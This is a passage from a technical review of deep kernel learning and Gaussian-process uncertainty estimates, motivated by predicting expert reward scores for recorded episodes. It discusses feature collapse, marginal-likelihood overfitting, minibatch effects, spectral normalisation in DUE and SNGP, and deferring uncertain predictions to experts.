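Van Amersfoort and colleagues show how this affects uncertainty by comparing three models on the two-moons dataset, a pair of interlocking crescents. An ordinary classifier made confident predictions everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. A DKL model with a plain fully connected network was also confident far from the data, despite its GP. Their constrained model, DUE, was confident on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere. Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included a GP applied directly to the two coordinates, and it also became uncertain away from the data. So a GP can recognize unfamiliar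 inputs when it uses the distances between the original points, and the overconfidence arises when an unconstrained network supplies the features.

### Photographs and house numbers

In a harder test, Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DKL classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They mixed its test images with SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about the house numbers. They used two existing DKL methods, SV-DKL (stochastic variational DKL) and GPDNN, which differ mainly in how they place the inducing points.

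| Method | Feature extractor | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | Unconstrained | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| SV-DKL | Constrained | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | Unconstrained | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| GPDNN | Constrained | 0.958 | 95.6% |

The unconstrained SV-DKL model classified almost 94% of the photographs correctly, but its uncertainty identified the house numbers no better than chance. GPDNN identified them better, but still worse than an ordinary classifier without a GP, which scored 0.932 in the same paper.

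However, the two extractors also differed in architecture. The unconstrained one was a VGG-19, an older design that passes each layer's output straight to the next. The constrained one was a Wide ResNet, whose residual connections add each block's input back to its output, with a limit on how far each layer can stretch distances (spectral normalisation). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of that limit from the effect of the architecture. Neither explains the gap between 0.498 and 0.876, since both of those models used VGG-19, so the GP approximation must have mattered as well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained all four models from scratch with the settings they had chosen for DUE, whereas the original methods started from a pretrained network, so the published recipes might have done better.

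Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, ran a cleaner comparison, though with ordinary classifiers instead of DKL. After training, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and treated images with low feature density as unfamiliar. On the same pair of datasets, adding spectral normalisation raised the score of a Wide ResNet from 0.961 to 0.979 and that of a VGG-16 from 0.893 to 0.896. Changing the architecture made a much bigger difference than adding spectral normalisation. They suggest this is because residual connections keep the features sensitive to changes in the input. But the VGG-16 also did worse than the Wide ResNet when they used the spread of class probabilities instead of feature density (0.858 against 0.944), so it may be a weaker network for this task.

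Two later papers support the same conclusion. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested DUE with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with both parts of the constraint. They attribute most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that adding spectral normalisation to an ordinary ResNet-18 made almost no difference on house numbers (0.945 without, 0.941 with).

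The choice of extractor can therefore determine whether a GP's uncertainty is useful on unfamiliar images, but the table above is weak evidence for spectral normalisation in particular. These image tests all use classification, so they don't measure how wide the error bars on a numerical reward would be.

### Why familiar test episodes can't reveal it

Two feature extractors could agree on every ordinary episode and differ only on episodes with broken vases. One gives these the same features as episodes with well-cleaned rooms, and the other places them far from all other episodes. Because no labeled episode contains a broken vase, the two extractors have identical marginal likelihoods. If no test episode contains one either, they also have identical RMSE, calibration and test log likelihood.

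In the four-episode example, a familiar test episode with a score of 1 has a negative log probability of −1.53 under both extractors. For a vase episode with a score of −1, the value is 266 under the extractor that merges and 1.6 under the other. If one test episode in a hundred were like this, the average loss would be 1.14 for the extractor that merges and −1.50 for the other. Log likelihood is therefore a good measure of this failure if the test set contains such episodes.

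Test sets usually don't contain unfamiliar inputs, because researchers typically split one dataset at random. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make this point about the UCI datasets, a collection of mostly small tables often used to compare regression methods. They conclude that test log likelihood on such data doesn't help compare models that may suffer from feature collapse. Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that both classified about 99% of the two-moons points correctly, although one gave strongly correlated features to both classes.

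*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* points out that a large fitted noise variance can mask collapsed epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the expert's scores are erratic and the model fits a noise standard deviation of 1. The interval for the vase episode's score will then look reasonably wide, but so will the interval for every familiar episode, so the expert still has no reason to check the vase episode first.

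A modeller who suspects collapse might measure how far new episodes lie from the labeled ones in feature space, but that distance is computed from the same features that lost the difference between them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found a related problem in reward models for language models, though it didn't use DKL. It compared language models trained with different strengths of a setting meant to keep them conservative. As the setting increased, their responses moved closer to the reward model's training data in feature space, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them. The paper measured distance to the average of the training examples, not to the nearest one, so a GP on the same features might have behaved differently.

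## Measured overfitting and the effect of batch size and label count

An ordinary test set will reveal a model that fits its labels too closely, although it won't detect the vase problem. Ober and colleagues tested for such overfitting on a toy problem and eight real datasets. They found that DKL often overfits when every training step uses all the labels, and does much better when each step uses a random minibatch. This matters for reward prediction because a modeller with a few dozen scores will normally use all of them at every step.

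On the toy problem, DKL overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error, even though the feature extractor was smaller than the 2015 DKL paper proposes for a dataset of that size. The extractor had layers of 100, 50 and 2 units, and each of the 10,000 training steps used all 200 points. Different random starts produced visibly different fits, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth made training only slightly more stable.

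Ober and colleagues then trained on a subsample of the same points. The overfitting became substantially worse, and the correlations between points rose further. The toy problem shows that this can happen, but they judged its fits from plots, without test scores.

### Five regression datasets

The scores come from five UCI datasets. Ober and colleagues split each one twenty times into 90% training data and 10% test data, and standardised the labels to have mean 0 and variance 1. A useful baseline is a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average with a standard deviation of 1, which has a test log likelihood of about −1.42 per example.

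They compared a plain sparse GP, a network trained on squared error, and DKL with the same number of layers as the network. The network and DKL each came in a full-batch version and a minibatch version, with 32 or 100 examples per step. All the deep models had a small weight decay. The table gives test log likelihoods, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Plain GP | Network, full batch | Network, minibatch | DKL, full batch | DKL, minibatch |
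|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −5.61 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.62 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.14 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

Boston, a set of 506 house-price records, is the smallest dataset and shows the problem most clearly. Full-batch DKL had a log marginal likelihood of 2.47 per example, against a bound of 0.47 for minibatch DKL and −1.66 for the plain GP. Its test log likelihood of −67.55 was by far the lowest of the three, mostly because its error bars were too narrow. Its predictions were only a little worse, with a test RMSE of 0.41 against 0.35 for minibatch DKL and 0.37 for the plain GP. If all the error bars were equally wide, that log likelihood and RMSE would imply a standard deviation of about 0.035, or a twelfth of the typical error.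 The same calculation for minibatch DKL gives about 0.18, or half the typical error.

On the Energy dataset, full-batch DKL's predictions were typically off by only 0.05, yet it scored worse than a model that ignores its inputs. This shows that an accurate model can have useless error bars even on data similar to its training data.

On four of the five datasets, full-batch DKL had the highest marginal likelihood (or ELBO) of the three GP models and the lowest test log likelihood, so choosing between them by marginal likelihood would have selected the worst model each time. On Kin40K, the exception, minibatch DKL had both the highest ELBO and the best test score. Ober and colleagues suggest that this dataset has little noise and is easy for a deep model. Another possible reason is that the full-batch model had not finished training. To save computing time, they stopped full-batch training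 after at most 8,000 steps, and on Kin40K the full-batch model ended with a higher training error than the minibatch one.

Ober and colleagues conclude that the marginal likelihood "can be worse than not being Bayesian at all". In the full-batch comparison, this holds on Energy, Power and Protein, where DKL scored below the plain network, but not on Boston and Kin40K, where it scored higher. With minibatches, DKL beat the network on every dataset except Protein and had the best score of all five models on Energy, Kin40K and Power. The plain GP was best on Boston and Protein.

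On Boston and Energy, full-batch DKL used the exact marginal likelihood while minibatch DKL used the ELBO with 100 inducing points, so the results don't isolate the effect of batch size. The approximation may itself have limited the overfitting. The comparison is cleaner on Power and Protein, where both versions used 1,000 inducing points. Minibatches still helped, but by only 0.18 nats per example on Power and 0.57 on Protein, compared with 66 on Boston. Power and Protein also have more training examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

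### Noise from minibatches

A minibatch gradient depends on which examples are in the batch, so it fluctuates from step to step. Researchers have long observed that this noise helps ordinary networks generalise, and they call this implicit regularisation because it doesn't come from a penalty added to the objective. Ober and colleagues argue that DKL's good published results are due more to this noise than to the marginal likelihood. They also think the noise helps DKL more than it helps plain networks.

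Wilson and colleagues disagree, writing that minibatches are often unnecessary and that full-batch DKL regularly performs well. They suggest either freezing a pretrained network or fine-tuning it on the marginal likelihood. Ober and colleagues had already tested both options on images.

### Estimating age from a photograph

UTKFace is a set of 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with age. Ober and colleagues trained on 20,000 of them and tested on the rest, using a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) that reduced each face to ten features. They trained one DKL model from scratch. For the frozen version, they trained the network on squared error and then fitted only the GP on top. For the fine-tuned version, they went on to train the network and the GP together on the ELBO. The table shows means over three runs, with standard errors for the log likelihood:

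| Model | Batch size | ELBO | Test RMSE | Test log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100 | – | 0.40 | −48.73 ± 1.64 |
| DKL from scratch | 100 | 0.92 | 0.40 | −6.88 ± 0.38 |
| DKL, frozen network | 100 | 1.05 | 0.31 | −7.55 ± 3.42 |
| DKL, fine-tuned | 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | −4.74 ± 1.35 |
| DKL, frozen network | 200 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −5.36 ± 4.78 |
| DKL, fine-tuned | 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | −10.43 ± 2.94 |

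Trained from scratch, DKL had the same RMSE as the plain network and a much better test log likelihood (−6.88 against −48.73), but the comparison favoured DKL. The network has no error bars of its own, so Ober and colleagues gave it a single noise level estimated from its training errors, which were about a tenth the size of its test errors. If they had estimated the noise from held-out faces, the network would have scored about −0.50. Every model in the table scored below −1.42, the score for ignoring the photograph and predicting the average age.

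Doubling the batch size raised the fine-tuned model's ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 and improved its RMSE, but its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43 because its error bars worsened by more than its predictions improved. At the larger batch size, the frozen network had a higher test log likelihood than the fine-tuned one, despite a much lower ELBO.

With only three runs, though, the gap of about 5 nats between the frozen and fine-tuned models at batch size 200 could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 4.8 and 2.9. Ober and colleagues also kept the number of training steps the same, so the model saw each face twice as often at batch size 200. Some of the decline may come from these extra passes over the data rather than the loss of noise.

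Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Doubling the batch size then lowered the fine-tuned model's test log likelihood from −0.76 to −1.55, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.17. The frozen model went from −0.92 to −0.63. This supports the claim that large batches hurt fine-tuning. It doesn't support the claim that DKL depends on minibatch noise more than plain networks do, because the plain network, given the same extra training, fell further, from −1.22 to −2.72. (Without augmentation, its score had barely moved.)

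The number of features also matters. With five features instead of ten, no augmentation and a batch size of 100, the frozen model had a test log likelihood of 0.37 and the fine-tuned one −2.61, although fine-tuning had raised the ELBO from 0.31 to 0.99. So freezing can be the better choice even with small batches. However, the frozen model's test RMSE was surprisingly low, at 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a plain network with five features. Ober and colleagues don't explain how a GP could more than halve the error using the features of an already trained network, so the size of the gain may not be reliable.

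### Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Ober and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. They also computed the log likelihood on just the misclassified test images, which measures how confident a model is when it is wrong:

| Model | Batch size | Accuracy | Test log likelihood | On misclassified images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
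| Network, trained further | 100 | 79% | −2.30 | −9.48 | 0.19 |
| DKL, frozen network | 100 | 78% | −1.14 | −5.10 | 0.14 |
| DKL, fine-tuned | 100 | 79% | −1.13 | −5.24 | 0.15 |
| Network, trained further | 500 | 79% | −2.88 | −10.77 | 0.19 |
| DKL, frozen network | 500 | 79% | −1.07 | −4.73 | 0.13 |
| DKL, fine-tuned | 500 | 79% | −1.45 | −6.63 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely changes, so the differences are almost entirely in confidence. A log likelihood of −5.24 means that, on a typical misclassified image, the fine-tuned model gave the correct class a probability of about 1 in 190, compared with 1 in 10 for blind guessing. At batch size 500, the fine-tuned model's probability fell to about 1 in 760, while the frozen model's rose from 1 in 160 to 1 in 110. The standard errors are small here, so the reversal between frozen and fine-tuned models is much better supported than it was on the faces.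 It also appeared with augmentation, where the larger batch lowered the fine-tuned model's test log likelihood from −0.64 to −0.84 and left the frozen model's almost unchanged.

Both DKL versions beat the plain network by a wide margin at either batch size. Here too, the larger batch worsened the plain network's result more (by 0.58 nats) than fine-tuned DKL's (by 0.32 nats).

DKL trained from scratch on these images reached only 63% accuracy with ten features, and with fifty features all three runs ended at 10%, which is chance. Those runs had a calibration error of 0.00, because a model that gives every class a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time.

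A smaller experiment used 5,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, full-batch training and a pretrained network. DKL reached a low training loss, but its test accuracy fell. The plain network also reached a training loss near zero, but its test accuracy did not fall. DKL on the frozen network had the highest training loss of the three and slightly higher test accuracy than the other two.

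Ober and colleagues attribute this to how low each loss can go. The ordinary classification loss can't go below zero, so it can't fall much further once a network fits the digits. The ELBO also contains a log determinant, which training can keep lowering by making points more correlated. Much as in their argument for regression, they don't work out how the other terms respond, but the measured drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

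### Training on a few dozen labels

These experiments all used more labels than a typical reward predictor would have. With thirty episodes there is no computational reason to use minibatches, so small-data DKL usually lacks the minibatch noise that reduced overfitting in the larger models. This is an inference, since Ober and colleagues did not vary the batch size on a dataset this small, but the results on Boston and the subsampled toy problem are consistent with it.

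A modeller could restore the noise by training on the ELBO with minibatches even when the dataset is small. The closest test is the Boston run with 32 examples per step, which did far better than full-batch training but still worse than a plain GP.

Freezing the network is another option, but the experiments above provide little evidence about how well it would work with thirty labels. Ober and colleagues trained their frozen networks on the same labels that the GP later used, and thirty scores can't train a large image network. The features would have to come from another source, such as a network pretrained on other data. The GP would then have only a few parameters to fit, but the features might miss what the expert cares about. In Ranković and Schwaller's search for chemical reactions, fine-tuning a language model on the marginal likelihood found far more of the best reactions than fixed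 features did, so freezing isn't always the right choice even when labels are scarce.

Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested DKL directly at this scale. They used 111 regression tasks, each asking how strongly molecules act on some protein, with 16 to 256 labeled molecules per task. Their DKL model combined features from a trainable graph network with a fingerprint, a standard list of the chemical fragments in a molecule. The plain GP used only fingerprints. They ranked eight methods by accuracy on each task, so a lower mean rank is better:

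| Labels per task | DKL | Plain GP on fingerprints | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.42 | 4.23 | 5.00 |
| 32 | 5.16 | 4.14 | 4.47 |
| 64 | 5.63 | 3.87 | 4.16 |
| 128 | 6.10 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| 256 | 6.35 | 3.07 | 3.56 |

The plain GP beat DKL at every size. More surprisingly, the gap was smallest with 16 labels and grew from there. If overfitting to scarce labels were the whole story, DKL should have caught up as labels were added. Ranks are relative, so DKL's accuracy may have improved while the other methods improved faster. It's also possible that 16 labels are too few for any single-task method to do well, which would bunch the ranks together. Training ran for 50 passes over the labels whatever their number, and that schedule may have suited some sizes better than others. (Deep kernels trained across many related tasks took the top two places at every size.)

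Chen and colleagues' comparison shows that a GP on well-chosen fixed features is a strong baseline when there are only a few dozen labels. They measured accuracy but not the quality of the error bars.

### Small-data successes in search

The small-data success that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of something that is expensive to test. A model predicts the result of each untried setting, with an error bar. A rule then selects settings whose predictions are either promising or uncertain, and the model is refitted after each round of tests. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared seven kinds of model for making these predictions, starting with 5 to 100 measurements.

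Li and colleagues describe DKL as "relatively competitive" in their abstract. It was competitive in the sense that networks with a probability distribution over every weight did not consistently beat it, so DKL's fixed weights were not an obvious handicap. It also matched a plain GP on two standard test functions with two inputs each, but did poorly on Ackley, a function with ten inputs and many local optima. In the overall ranking, Li and colleagues place it among the weaker models, behind plain GPs. One of their problems resembles reward prediction quite closely: tuning the twelve parameters of a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, to get the highest average reward. The plain GP found the best settings for that problem.

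The results were different on problems with very many inputs, where searches began with 100 measurements. Plain GPs did badly, and the neural models, among which Li and colleagues count DKL, found higher rewards. These results are relevant because recordings of episodes also have very many inputs. The best model, however, was a GP that learns no features and uses a fixed kernel derived from an infinitely wide network. Li and colleagues conclude that a strong prior from the network's architecture helped more than learned features.

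The study also used held-out data rather than relying on the marginal likelihood alone. In each round, it trained its neural models on 80% of the measurements and used the other 20% to choose settings, including the noise variance. The smallest noise variance it considered was 0.1, on labels with variance 1. If DKL kept that value during training, the high noise floor would have limited how much it could gain by merging points with equal labels. So the study supports careful use of DKL on small datasets, but not the 2015 claim that DKL needs no cross-validation.

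A model's mistakes also do less harm in search than in reward prediction. When a model wrongly predicts an excellent result, the search tests that setting and the next fit corrects the mistake, whereas a reward predictor's confident mistakes are used without this check.

Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, measured both search and calibration by simulating an experiment on existing data. A microscope can photograph a spot on a specimen and separately measure its spectrum. The model predicts the strength of the spectrum from the photograph, much as a reward predictor estimates a score from a recording. Each run began with twelve labeled spots and had a budget for very roughly a hundred more. After each new spectrum, Kalinin refitted the model from scratch and chose either the spot with the strongest predicted spectrum or the one with the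 widest error bar.

The table compares DKL with a random forest, whose error bars come from the disagreement between its trees, on 300 held-out spots. Coverage is the share of true values inside the 95% intervals. The last column is the rank correlation between the width of the error bar and the size of the error:

| Model | Next spot chosen by | RMSE | Coverage | Correlation of width with error |
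|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Highest prediction | 35.2 | 87% | 0.23 |
| Random forest | Widest error bar | 34.0 | 84% | 0.23 |
| DKL | Highest prediction | 45.5 | 78% | 0.53 |
| DKL | Widest error bar | 38.0 | 88% | 0.19 |

DKL's 95% intervals contained the true value 78% to 88% of the time with the fitted noise included, and 69% to 73% of the time without it. DKL was therefore overconfident, but much less so than in the full-batch results on Boston. Under the second selection rule, its coverage was slightly better than the random forest's. Under the first rule, its coverage was the worst of the four, but its error bars were the best at ranking errors, so an expert who could check only a few spots would have found more of the large errors with DKL.

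DKL was very good at search, finding the strongest response in 8 of 12 runs when it chose spots by uncertainty, while the random forest found it in 2 of 12 at best. But DKL predicted the whole specimen less accurately than the random forest and learned more slowly. By Kalinin's fitted learning curves, DKL needed about 97 labels to achieve half of its possible improvement, and the random forest needed about 31. With all 1,543 available labels, DKL was more accurate. Its predictions also improved, to an RMSE of about 33, when the simulated microscope alternated between one sharp photograph and one spectrum, so some of its error came from blurred or badly framed photographs.

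Kalinin also found that when a new label reduced DKL's average uncertainty, the model's prediction error rose about 48% of the time. A modeller therefore can't assume that the predictor is improving when its uncertainty falls as the expert scores more episodes, and needs held-out scores to check. Kalinin's coverage figures may also be optimistic for new material, because all the data came from one specimen and the training and test photographs overlapped.

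## Constraining the network to preserve distances

The vase episode gets a narrow error bar because the network gives it the same features as a well-cleaned room. One remedy is to restrict the network so that it can't merge inputs so freely. The usual restriction makes the feature extractor g bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two inputs x and x′

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are fixed positive numbers. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, because different inputs must get different features. The upper bound prevents the opposite failure, in which the network pulls two nearly identical recordings far apart and so can give them unrelated predictions.

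A very long length scale in the GP could still weaken the lower bound, because it makes every distance small by comparison. But it also raises the correlation between episodes with unequal scores, which the marginal likelihood penalises, as it does for a plain GP. The ratio L₂/L₁ therefore matters most, because the smaller it is, the less the network can merge equally scored episodes while keeping others apart.

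### Residual blocks and spectral normalisation

A residual block computes a correction h(x) and adds it to its input, so the output is x + h(x). Suppose h multiplies distances by at most α, where α is below 1. If two inputs are a distance of 1 apart, their corrections differ by at most α, so the outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α apart. A stack of B blocks then has L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ. Liu and colleagues built the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) on this result. Without the residual connection, limiting how much a layer stretches distances gives only the upper bound, because a layer that outputs zero for every input meets the limit but reduces all distances to zero.

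Enforcing the limit requires controlling how far each layer's weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The maximum stretch is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. Computing it exactly at every training step is slow, so spectral normalisation estimates it by power iteration. Each round takes a vector u, computes Wᵀu, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by W. The length of this product is the estimate λ, and the product rescaled to length 1 is the u for the next round. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, the method multiplies W by c/λ.

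If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between them gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. One round per training step is usually enough because the weights change little between steps. The estimate approaches the true value from below, as *To Predict or to Reject* (2023) notes, so the rescaled matrix can slightly exceed the limit.

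The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on α, as the table below shows for a network with three residual blocks. The last column shows how far apart two recordings must be, in length scales, for the lower bound to ensure a correlation of 0.5 or less. In the four-episode example, the standard deviation for the vase episode rose from 0.05 to 0.61 once its correlation with the clean-room episodes fell to 0.5.

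| α | L₁ | L₂ | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.000125 | 7.4 | 9,400 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 0.95 for DUE's small networks, which guarantees almost nothing. For photographs they used a limit of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. A limit of 3 gives no lower bound, because h(x) could equal −x and the block would then output zero for every input. A trained network may stay far from these worst cases, but the theorem doesn't ensure that it will, so support for DUE has to come from experiments.

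Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that a much stricter limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which leaves the network little room to learn. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) reports that SNGP with a limit of 0.1 did not fully separate unfamiliar points from the training data. The paper attributes this to the looseness of SNGP's bound and proposes a different kind of layer with the same theoretical limits.

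### Gradient penalties and reversible networks

DUQ, an earlier method from van Amersfoort's group, adds a penalty to the training loss instead. At every training input, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the size of the network's gradient and a fixed target. It is "two-sided" because it penalizes gradients that are too small as much as those that are too large. The penalty is easy to write down, but it only encourages the network to preserve distances, and the result is sensitive to the penalty's weight. It also slows training, which has to differentiate through a gradient. Liu and colleagues add that a target of 1 suits residual networks badly, because a block can meet it by shrinking its correction to zero.

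Reversible networks can guarantee both bounds because their layers lose no information, but they need much more memory and can be difficult to train. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead uses a network whose two constants the modeller sets directly. DUQ detected unfamiliar images better with this network than with its usual penalty. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) penalises violations of both bounds and notes that, without residual connections, the activation function must satisfy them too. The common ReLU function doesn't, because it turns every negative number into zero.

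### How DUE and SNGP are trained

DUE is ordinary DKL with inducing points and a constrained network. Training goes as follows:

1. Pass 1,000 random training examples through the untrained network. Group their features into M clusters and put an inducing point at each cluster's centre.
2. Set the starting length scale to the average distance between these features, so that a typical pair starts with a correlation of about 0.61 under a squared-exponential kernel.
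3. For each minibatch, apply spectral normalisation, compute the features and the GP's predictions, and evaluate the ELBO.
4. Update the network weights, inducing points, approximate posterior and kernel settings together by gradient ascent on the ELBO, then go to the next minibatch.

Batch normalisation needs a correction because it divides each channel of the features by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, which can stretch distances by up to the largest value of |γ| / √variance. SNGP does not constrain this factor, but Van Amersfoort and colleagues found values up to about 12 in trained networks, with 95% of channels above 1. DUE therefore reduces γ whenever the factor exceeds the limit.

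DUE needs no pretraining. On CIFAR-10, each pass over the data took about 3% longer than with a standard network. DUE worked as well with ten inducing points as with a thousand.

SNGP constrains the network in the same way but approximates the GP differently. It replaces the kernel with J random features, usually 1,024:

φⱼ(x) = √(2s²/J) cos(aⱼ · g(x) + bⱼ)

The aⱼ are random Gaussian vectors and the bⱼ are random phases, all fixed before training. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, so the GP becomes a linear model with J output weights. SNGP trains the network and these weights on an ordinary loss, such as squared error, plus a penalty on the output weights, so its objective has no log determinant.

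The uncertainty comes from one extra calculation in the last pass through the data. A Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the fitted output weights, with a covariance given by the curvature of the loss. For numerical scores with noise variance σ², this gives

A = I + (1/σ²) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

variance = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)

For classification, the factor 1/σ² becomes p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For regression, the Laplace approximation is exact when the features are fixed, because the loss is quadratic in the output weights.

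### Uncertainty far from the data

The two approximations behave differently when there is a lot of data. A squared-exponential kernel falls to zero with distance, so even a million labels in one region don't reduce the variance in a distant one. Cosines don't fade with distance, and every label adds to A, so enough labels determine all J output weights and make the variance small everywhere.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the middle of the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide. With a million, it was as narrow as on the data, although none of the added points fell in the gap. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar in both cases.

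The inducing-point approximation has flaws too. On a similar problem, Liu and colleagues found that a variational GP's mean did not return to the prior value in the gap, because the mean depended on where the inducing points were. Random features followed the exact GP more closely, apart from some ripples.

With a few dozen scored episodes, neither problem matters much. Thirty labels can determine at most 30 of the 1,024 directions in SNGP's weight space. An exact GP on the constrained features also takes little compute at this size, and it avoids both approximations.

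### Comparison with an ensemble

A common and expensive way to get uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starts and combine their predictions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10, using uncertainty to pick out the SVHN house numbers:

| Method | Relative running time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |
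| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |

The ensemble's AUROC is higher by 0.009, but each figure has a standard error of 0.005, so five runs are too few to establish which is better at this task. The ensemble's accuracy is one point higher, a difference well outside the error.

The order of the other methods is even less certain. In 2022, Liu and colleagues measured 0.960 for SNGP and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten on the same two datasets with the same kind of network. They used the highest class probability to measure confidence, whereas van Amersfoort and colleagues used the entropy of all the probabilities. With a third measure, SNGP reached 0.984. Such choices change the result by more than the gap between DUE and the ensemble.

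### Deferring uncertain treatment effects

The test most similar to reward prediction is a regression problem with fairly little data, from about 750 infants in the Infant Health and Development Program. The model predicts how much a treatment would change a particular infant's outcome, and defers to an expert if the prediction is too uncertain. The dataset includes each infant's true treatment effect, which no real trial could observe because the same infant can't both receive and not receive the treatment.

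Van Amersfoort and colleagues gave the infant's characteristics to a three-layer residual network with a limit of 0.95. They appended a 1 for treatment or a 0 for no treatment to the features, then used the GP to predict both outcomes jointly. The predicted effect is the mean of the difference y₁ − y₀, and its uncertainty is

Var(y₁ − y₀) = Var(y₁) + Var(y₀) − 2 Cov(y₁, y₀)

The covariance is needed because an error common to both predictions cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The variance is large when the data lack either treated or untreated infants similar to this one, which is when a comparison can't be trusted.

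They repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each time they trained on 63% of the infants, used 27% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 10%, or about 75 infants. They then deferred the most uncertain tenth of the test cases, or a random tenth as a baseline. In a harder version of the dataset, where the training and test infants differ systematically, they deferred half. The table gives the RMSE of the predicted effects:

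| Method | Random 10% | Most uncertain 10% | Shifted data, random 50% | Shifted data, most uncertain 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (decision trees) | 1.90 | 1.60 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| BCEVAE (autoencoder with dropout) | 1.80 | 1.47 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| DKLITE (deep kernel with autoencoder) | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| TARNet with dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
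| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

(TARNet is a standard neural network for treatment effects. Dropout switches off random units, and repeated predictions with different units off give a measure of uncertainty.)

DUE had the lowest error in every column. Deferring the most uncertain cases instead of random ones cut its RMSE from 0.91 to 0.48, and cut DKLITE's from 1.74 to 1.34. If random deferral leaves the average squared error unchanged, these figures imply that the tenth of infants with the widest error bars accounted for roughly three quarters of DUE's squared error. The share is about 60% for the ensemble and a little under half for DKLITE. An expert with time to review only that tenth would therefore have caught most of DUE's large mistakes.

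On the shifted data, DUE's advantage came more from its predictions than from its uncertainty estimates. Deferring cases by uncertainty reduced RMSE by 36% for DUE and by 45% for TARNet with dropout.

The experiment is good evidence that a deep kernel can support deferral, but weaker evidence that the constraint helps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues didn't include DUE without spectral normalisation in the comparison, and DKLITE differs from DUE in other ways, such as training an autoencoder at the same time. They also used about 200 validation infants to decide when to stop training, several times as many labels as a typical reward predictor has in total. Each infant is described by a short list of characteristics, so distances between inputs are more meaningful than distances between videos would be.

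### Distances between recordings

Many networks for images and video contain downsampling layers, which shrink the data. A layer that averages each block of four pixels gives identical outputs for any two images with the same block averages, so it has no lower bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this DUE's main limitation. Liu and colleagues note that their theorem requires the input and the features to have the same dimension. An extractor that turns an hour of video into a short vector can't meet this requirement, so at best it preserves distances approximately.

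Even perfect preservation might not help, because the distance between two recordings may have little to do with the difference in reward. Suppose one new episode has a red carpet covering half of every frame, and another has a broken vase covering 1% of every frame. If each affected pixel changes by the same amount, the carpet episode is about seven times (the square root of 50) as far from the labeled episodes as the vase episode is. A network that preserves these distances would make the predictor more uncertain about the carpet, so the expert would check that episode first, even though the broken vase matters more to the reward.

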